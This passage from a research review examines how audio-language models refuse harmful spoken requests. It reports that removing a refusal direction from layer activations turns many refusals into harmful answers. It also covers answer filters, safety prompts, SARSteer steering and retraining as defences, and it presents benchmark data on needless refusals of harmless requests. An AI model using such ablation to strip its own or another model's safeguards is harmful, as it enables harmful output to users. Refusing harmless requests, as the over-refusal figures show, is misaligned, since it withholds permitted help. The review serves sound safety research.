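The recordings contain exactly the words of the typed requests, so shared wording could have produced some of the transfer. Foo and Lee therefore tested 47 recordings of paraphrases that shared few words with the originals. Removing the layer-16 direction, which they had recalculated on other pairs, had 75% as much effect as it did with the original wording. The model may also form something like a transcript internally and then treat it as text, which would let speech trigger the refusals learned on text. These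 tests cannot distinguish this route from a more direct one.

Foo and Lee describe the language model as inherited, but Qwen2.5-Omni's developers trained it further on speech and other inputs, so the transfer from text to speech in the finished model does not show that the direction existed in the original text model. DeSTA2.5, another of the five models, is better evidence because its developers kept its language model, Llama 3.1, frozen. Removing the direction at layer 20 lowered the margin by 6.03. That layer's contribution to refusing speech therefore comes from weights that speech training did not change. But DeSTA2.5 gives Llama a transcript alongside the audio features, so some of its refusals may be ordinary refusals of text.

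### How much does the small effect at the interface show?

The contrast between −7.10 and −0.013 is striking, but it doesn't mean that the sound is irrelevant. When Foo and Lee set the speech encoder's output to zero in 16 recordings, the margin fell by 4.7. The language model evidently needs information from the recording to refuse it. (If these recordings started near the average of 6.85, the margin stayed positive even with no usable sound. A reply to an unintelligible recording can also begin with "I'm sorry".)

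Foo and Lee also calculated the direction differently in the two places. In the language model, they used the last position, where the model has already combined the whole request and is about to answer. The interface has no such position, so they averaged over all the short stretches of audio in a recording. Whether a request is harmful usually depends on how its words combine, and an average over time may lose most of that information. Removing one average direction from the word vectors of a typed request might have just as little effect, and testing this would show whether the result is specific to speech.

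Foo and Lee accept that the interface could carry the relevant information in a distributed or position-dependent form. Their test inside the encoder is even less conclusive, because only 2% to 3% of the change they made remained after the encoder's later processing.

The results for layer 8 are another reason for caution about single removals. A simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at every tested layer of the language model, including layer 8, but removing the direction there had about one seventieth of the effect it had at layer 16. The early layers may contain the distinction without the refusal depending on it, or later layers may compensate when a single early layer loses the direction. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, but that range includes layer 15, which has a large effect of its own, so the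 contribution of the earlier layers remains unclear.

### Harmful content or the form of the request

The harmful requests are phrased as natural commands, while Foo and Lee generated the harmless ones from templates. The direction may therefore partly separate natural phrasing from templates. When they recalculated it with naturally phrased harmless prompts from XSTest, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, which is smaller than the threshold of 3.55 they had used to mark the important layers. This effect still lowers the ratio by a factor of six and is far larger than the −0.03 at layer 8.

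As another check, they divided harmless requests into two groups in eight different ways and calculated a direction between the groups each time. Removing these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by up to 1.89. The smaller figure, −1.79, is within that range, so on its own it is weak evidence that the direction has to do with harm.

It could also be an underestimate. XSTest is designed to detect needless refusals, so its harmless prompts are written to resemble harmful ones. If they already push the model partway towards refusing, subtracting their average removes part of the refusal signal from the direction. Using natural harmless requests that don't sound dangerous would avoid both problems. Foo and Lee say only that the direction is linked to refusal, not that it represents harmfulness.

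### When the margin moves and the answer does not

The table shows the results for all five models. The last column gives the share of original refusals that became harmful answers after the removal, according to the HarmBench classifier.

| Model | Spoken harmful requests refused (%) | Margin before removal | Change in margin | Refusals turned into harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100 | 6.85 | −7.10 (layer 16) | 75 |
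| DeSTA2.5 | 87 | 8.18 | −6.03 (layer 20) | 0 |
| Ultravox | 83 | 13.12 | −7.69 (layer 20) | 10 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68 | 2.97 | −4.22 (layer 20) | 24 |
| Voxtral | 60 | 4.08 | −5.56 (layer 18) | 49 |

Foo and Lee decided in advance that a model should refuse at least 70% of the harmful requests and answer at least 80% of the harmless ones. Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral did not meet these criteria, but the researchers report their results anyway. Audio Flamingo 3 refused 41 harmful requests, or 68%, which implies a total of about 60, so one more refusal would have brought it to 70%. The researchers tested its direction on the same 41 requests they derived it from, so the size of its effect is hard to compare with the other models' effects.

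In every model, the language model's layers had much larger effects than the tested interface. At the interface, the margin fell by 0.004 in Voxtral and 0.07 in DeSTA2.5, and rose by 0.40 in Ultravox. The pattern holds across three families of language model, so it is unlikely to be specific to Qwen.

The margin fell by 6 to 8 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, DeSTA2.5 and Ultravox, but three quarters of the refusals became harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, a tenth in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5. The models' original margins may explain much of this difference. Subtracting the change from the original margin leaves about 2 points in DeSTA2.5 and 5 in Ultravox, so both would still favour a refusal on average. The other three models end up slightly below zero. This calculation is rough because the margins before removal and the changes come from separate runs, and it does not explain why Ultravox lost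 more refusals than DeSTA2.5.

The first word also predicts the rest of the answer imperfectly. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched the full answer's label in 97% of cases when the margin was more than 3 points from zero. After the removal, when most margins were close to zero, it matched in 70%. In Roh and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, the connection between the internal refusal signal and the answers was similarly loose.

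### Why other models fail to refuse

Foo and Lee also tried LLaMA-Omni but excluded it because it refused almost no spoken requests, which left little refusal to remove. The five models they kept all refuse most harmful speech. For such models, the experiment supports the view that refusing speech depends on the language model, and largely on the same direction as refusing text. A developer who weakens that part of the language model should expect to lose refusals of both spoken and typed requests.

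The reverse does not follow. LLaMA-Omni kept its backbone's refusals of typed requests, so a language model that can refuse is evidently not enough.

*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on failures of this kind. The researchers studied three models that accept audio, images and video, including the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, which gave harmful answers to 56.6% of the audio requests in one benchmark. They calculated the average shift in activations between typed requests and versions with the same meaning in other media, excluding any movement along the refusal direction. The further requests had shifted, the more the refused and answered ones overlapped along the refusal direction, and the more often the model gave harmful answers.

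Guo and colleagues then subtracted part of the shift, and the models generally gave harmful answers less often. The shift is at right angles to the refusal direction, so subtracting it does not directly push a request towards refusal. The later layers did that, more strongly for harmful requests than for harmless ones. This suggests that the models could still recognise the harm once the input looked more like text. But Guo and colleagues estimated one shift for audio, images and video together, and image-only requests moved furthest in the model whose activations they plotted, so it is uncertain how much of the effect applies to plain speech.

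A researcher could test LLaMA-Omni directly and fairly simply by calculating the refusal direction from typed requests and measuring how far spoken harmful requests shift the model's activations along it at each layer, as Wang and colleagues did for Qwen2.5-Omni. If the activations hardly shift, speech fails to activate the refusal signal. If they shift in the middle layers but the model still complies, the signal is lost between those layers and the answer.

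## What restores refusals to spoken requests, and at what cost

The simplest remedy leaves the audio-language model unchanged and blocks its harmful answers before they reach the user. Peng and colleagues tested two such filters on their twelve models' answers to the 246 plain spoken requests. They also tested three safety prompts, which tell the model to decline harmful requests. To measure any loss of usefulness on ordinary questions, they had the models answer the spoken OpenBookQA science questions from VoiceBench. The table gives averages over the twelve models.

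| Defence | Harmful answers (%) | OpenBookQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 40.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, filter | 0.4 | 40.2 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, filter | 12.6 | 40.1 |
| JailbreakBench, prompt | 11.9 | 38.1 |
| AdaShield, prompt | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| FigStep, prompt | 9.2 | 38.0 |

### A filter on the answer

Llama Guard missed only about a dozen of the models' roughly 635 harmful answers, while Azure's filter missed more than half. Azure's filter screens for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but 57% of the requests concern illegal acts, misinformation, high-risk uses or ways around safety measures, which those four categories cover poorly.

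Both filters received only the answer, not the request. Peng and colleagues left out the request because they also tested attacks with distorted recordings, which were hard to transcribe. Plain recordings are easy to transcribe, as the Whisper pipelines show, so a developer could also give the filter a transcript of the request.

A filter shrinks the spoken-typed gap that a user sees. If it stops a share c of harmful answers, whether the request was spoken or typed, the remaining gap is

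$$(1-c)(h_S-h_T),$$

where h_S and h_T are the model's own harmful-answer rates. Llama Guard stopped about 98% of the harmful answers on average. At that rate, LLaMA-Omni's gap of 49 points would shrink to about one point. But LLaMA-Omni would still write a harmful answer to 59% of the spoken requests. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, and on any topic that the filter misses, the whole gap returns.

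The OpenBookQA scores are also a weak test of whether filtering blocks harmless answers. The prompt asked the models to give only the letter of their chosen option, which leaves a filter nothing to block. A better test would use harmless questions, such as ones about medicines or locks, where a good answer contains words that also occur in harmful answers.

### Safety prompts

Peng and colleagues adapted the three prompts, which were written for other kinds of model, by replacing words such as "image" with "audio", so the FigStep prompt includes an instruction to check for text in the audio. Each prompt still cut harmful answers roughly in half. A similar prompt had removed nearly all harmful answers to AdvBench requests in Roh and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

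The AdaShield prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points, though the paper describes this as a loss of "up to" 6.3%. Some models lost far more. DiVA fell from 36.0% to 9.7% and Qwen2-Audio from 44.2% to 25.3%, and these two account for three fifths of the total loss. They were also the open models that needed the prompt least, since they gave the fewest harmful answers to plain speech without any defence. SALMONN and SpeechGPT scored under 4% without the prompt, far below chance, so their accuracy could barely fall.

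The AdaShield prompt instructs the model to reply "I am sorry" to suspicious content, so some of the lost answers may be refusals of science questions. Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on harder material, pairs of harmful and harmless FigStep questions that differ in only a few words. With AdaShield, Qwen3-Omni's harmful-answer rate fell from 7.2% to 3.6%, but its refusals of harmless questions rose from 1.0% to 55.2%. The trade-off was better in Voxtral, whose harmful-answer rate fell from 34.0% to 2.4%, but it still refused 54% of the harmless questions.

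### SARSteer

Lin and colleagues propose SARSteer to increase refusals without this drawback. It changes the model's activations during the answer, without retraining. They first ran 100 harmful spoken questions through the model twice, once as usual and once with "I cannot assist with that" added to the typed instruction. At each layer, the difference between the two runs' average activations gives a vector v that points towards refusal.

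Adding v to every request would also make the model refuse more harmless ones. Lin and colleagues therefore took the activations for 100 harmless questions, found the ten directions in which these vary most, and removed the part of v that lies along them. If the columns of U are those ten directions, the activation h becomes

$$h' = h + 0.1\,(I-UU^{\top})\,v.$$

SARSteer makes this change for every request, with no step that decides whether the request is harmful.

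The table shows results for 250 spoken pairs of FigStep questions that Lin and colleagues had not used to calculate the vector. The last column, calculated from their reported balanced score, is the share of harmful questions refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, in percentage points. A model that refused every harmful question and no harmless ones would score 100.

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Difference in refusals (points) |
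|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 → 10.8 | 40.4 → 59.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 → 10.0 | 22.8 → 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.0 → 31.2 | 43.6 → 60.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 → 5.2 | 90.6 → 88.0 |
| Voxtral Mini | 34.0 → 30.0 | 42.8 → 38.4 |

SARSteer clearly helped Qwen2-Audio, and the result held over five runs with different random seeds. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests on 44 topics, the share of harmful answers fell from 27.5% to 13.4% for Qwen2-Audio and from 12.5% to 6.1% for Kimi-Audio. Both models' scores for general conversation about audio changed by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

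The newer models gained less from SARSteer. Voxtral's refusals of harmful questions fell from about 43% to 39%, so its slightly lower rate of harmful answers did not come from more refusals. None of the three newer models refused more than 1.6% of the harmless questions. Qwen2-Audio refused 21.6% of harmless questions without SARSteer. Its rate with SARSteer is uncertain, because a 59.9-point difference between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless questions is compatible with any harmless refusal rate up to 40%.

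Every recording in these tests came with the typed instruction to generate detailed steps, the same instruction that produced Qwen2-Audio's large gap in the first comparison with its backbone. SARSteer may therefore mostly be correcting the effect of pairing speech with that instruction. Lin and colleagues tested the audio models' answers only on spoken requests, so their results don't show whether the gap between spoken and typed requests narrowed.

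Their measures of refusal and harm also overlap. Before any defence, Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0% of the harmful questions according to a phrase list and gave harmful answers to 51.6% according to a judge model, so at least 13.6% of the answers counted as both refusals and harmful. When people checked 500 answers, they disagreed with the judge on 46, and in 43 of these the judge had labelled a safe answer harmful. All 43 began with a refusal and went on to related but harmless material, such as advice on prevention. Lin and colleagues conclude that they have, if anything, underestimated SARSteer's benefit, but that holds only if SARSteer doesn't change how often a model adds such material after refusing.

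### Does steering from text work on speech?

Lin and colleagues report that steering methods designed for text models fail on audio. Foo and Lee found that in Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction calculated from typed requests had almost the same effect on spoken requests as one calculated from speech. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Lin and colleagues used recordings, not text, to calculate the vectors that failed. SARSteer's own vector comes from adding a typed sentence to spoken requests, and where it works, it supports Foo and Lee's view that speech and text share a refusal signal.

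The remaining disagreement is about directions calculated from speech. Lin and colleagues say that the activations for spoken harmful and harmless questions are so far apart in Qwen2-Audio that the difference between them is useless for steering, and they describe the resulting vectors as noise. On a similarity measure from 0 to 1, the activations for harmful and harmless questions scored 0.06 when spoken and 0.67 when typed.

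In Qwen2.5-Omni, the vector pointing from harmful to harmless questions cut refusals of harmful questions from about 44% to 2%, a drop that noise is unlikely to have caused. The vector's sign alone explains the drop, so a fair test of the method as a defence would reverse the vector. The vector from answered to refused questions also lowered refusals in all three newer models, and this effect is still unexplained. The refused and answered questions may have differed in topic, in which case the vector would partly represent topic.

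Foo and Lee mostly removed a direction at one layer and measured how strongly the model's first word leaned towards refusal, while Lin and colleagues added a vector at every layer throughout the answer and judged the full text. A researcher could connect the two results by calculating a direction only from typed requests, adding it when the model is given spoken requests it normally answers, and counting full refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

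### Training on spoken requests

Retraining changes how the model itself responds to speech. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) retrained three generations of Qwen audio models. They took 700 harmful questions from the text dataset BeaverTails and had GPT-4 Turbo change one to three words in each to make it harmless. They then used a synthesiser to turn both versions into speech.

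Their method acts on the final internal state before the answer begins. If h₀ is the original model's state, the retrained model learns to produce

$$h_0+v \ \text{ for harmful questions} \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_0-v \ \text{ for harmless ones.}$$

Yang and colleagues obtained v by subtracting the average state for harmless questions from the average state for harmful questions that came with an explicit request to refuse. They kept only the components that most raise the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal. A penalty on changes to the weights limited damage to other abilities. The audio encoder stayed frozen, and training took about 35 minutes on two graphics cards.

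They compared this with simply training the model to start its answers to harmful questions with "I" and its answers to harmless ones with its usual first word. The test used the 350 FigStep questions from the same group's earlier study, with the typed instruction for speech and the wrapped version for text. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced harmful answers and the gap between spoken and typed requests in percentage points.

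| Model | Training | Spoken | Typed | Gap | Harmless questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | None | 56.65 | 19.49 | 37.16 | 1.14 |
| | First word | 7.60 | 3.77 | 3.83 | 7.83 |
| | Internal state | 7.54 | 0.46 | 7.08 | 2.51 |
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 28.11 | 10.93 | 17.18 | 1.31 |
| | First word | 2.63 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 10.11 |
| | Internal state | 5.94 | 2.80 | 3.14 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 10.00 | 13.09 | −3.09 | 1.66 |
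| | First word | 2.23 | 2.57 | −0.34 | 6.17 |
| | Internal state | 2.06 | 2.69 | −0.63 | 2.17 |

Both kinds of training removed most of the gap in the two older models. Reshaping the internal state raised refusals of harmless questions by an average of 0.88 points, while first-word training raised them by 6.7 points. In conversation tests after reshaping, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni scored about as well as before, but Qwen-Audio's score fell from 6.03 to 5.43 out of 10.

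The test probably underestimates how often the models refuse harmless questions, because its harmless questions were made the same way as those used in training, by having GPT-4 Turbo alter harmful ones. The share of components to keep in Qwen2-Audio was also chosen after comparing results on the test questions. Lin and colleagues used similar harmless questions with the same instruction and found that the original Qwen2-Audio refused 21.6% of them, compared with 1.3% in this test. Their list of refusal phrases may account for part of the difference, because it includes "avoid" and "regret", which can easily occur in a helpful answer.

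Training models on examples of safe answers can make them give more harmful ones. Yang and colleagues also trained the models on 1,400 spoken questions, some harmful and some harmless, with complete answers that the dataset's creators had labelled safe. Qwen2.5-Omni's harmful-answer rate on speech then rose from 10% to 34%, and Qwen2-Audio's rate on text rose from 11% to 36%. Yang and colleagues attribute the increases to a mismatch between the available training data and the combinations of speech and text that the models accept. A variant that trained models to switch to a refusal after starting a harmful answer nearly eliminated Qwen-Audio's harmful answers, but the model refused 85% of the harmless questions.

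The amount of data also matters. Lin and colleagues repeated the reshaping method on Qwen2-Audio with only 100 training samples, and the model's harmful-answer rate on FigStep stayed at about 52%. They compare this with SARSteer, which used the same small set, but this comparison doesn't show how the two methods would compare if the reshaping method had its full training data.

### Refusing requests that only sound harmful

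Many audio-language models already refuse too many harmless requests before anyone adds a defence. *AOR-Bench* measures this with spoken requests that sound harmful alone but are harmless when heard with their background sound, for instance during an emergency response. It pairs each of 50 background scenes with ten synthetic spoken requests and varies the voices to reach 3,000 recordings. Human raters checked 50 recordings and judged 92% of the requests harmful without the background and 95% harmless with it.

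All twelve models refused some of the harmless combinations, at rates from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table shows the five open models. The refusal rates for speech without a background are calculated from the combined score the benchmark reports for each model.

| Model | Harmful: speech alone, refused (%) | Harmless: speech with background, refused (%) |
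|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 90.4 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.8 | 48.8 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 63.6 | 26.8 |
| MiMo-Audio | 41.2 | 18.0 |

Qwen3-Omni refused fewer harmful requests than Qwen2-Audio but almost three times as many harmless ones, so refusing more harmful speech does not by itself explain a high rate of needless refusals. Qwen2-Audio's low rate of needless refusals may not come from understanding the scene, because background sound could also make the request harder to hear. Adding a written description of the background reduced needless refusals in every model, which suggests that the models had made too little use of the sound itself.

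These requests are unusually difficult, so the rates do not show how often a model refuses everyday questions. In SpeechJBB, which has no background sounds, Qwen3-Omni refused 19.4% of the harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* also has no fully typed version, so it cannot show whether models refuse harmless requests more often when the requests are spoken.

A system prompt that stressed safety raised needless refusals to as much as 100%. A prompt that asked the model to reason about the background and the speaker's intention lowered them from 43% to 18% for GPT-Audio and from 31% to 5% for Gemini 3. The results for this prompt cover only harmless recordings, so the models may also have refused fewer harmful requests. When the developers steered three open models away from refusal, needless refusals and refusals of harmful requests both fell, and the score that combines the two got worse.
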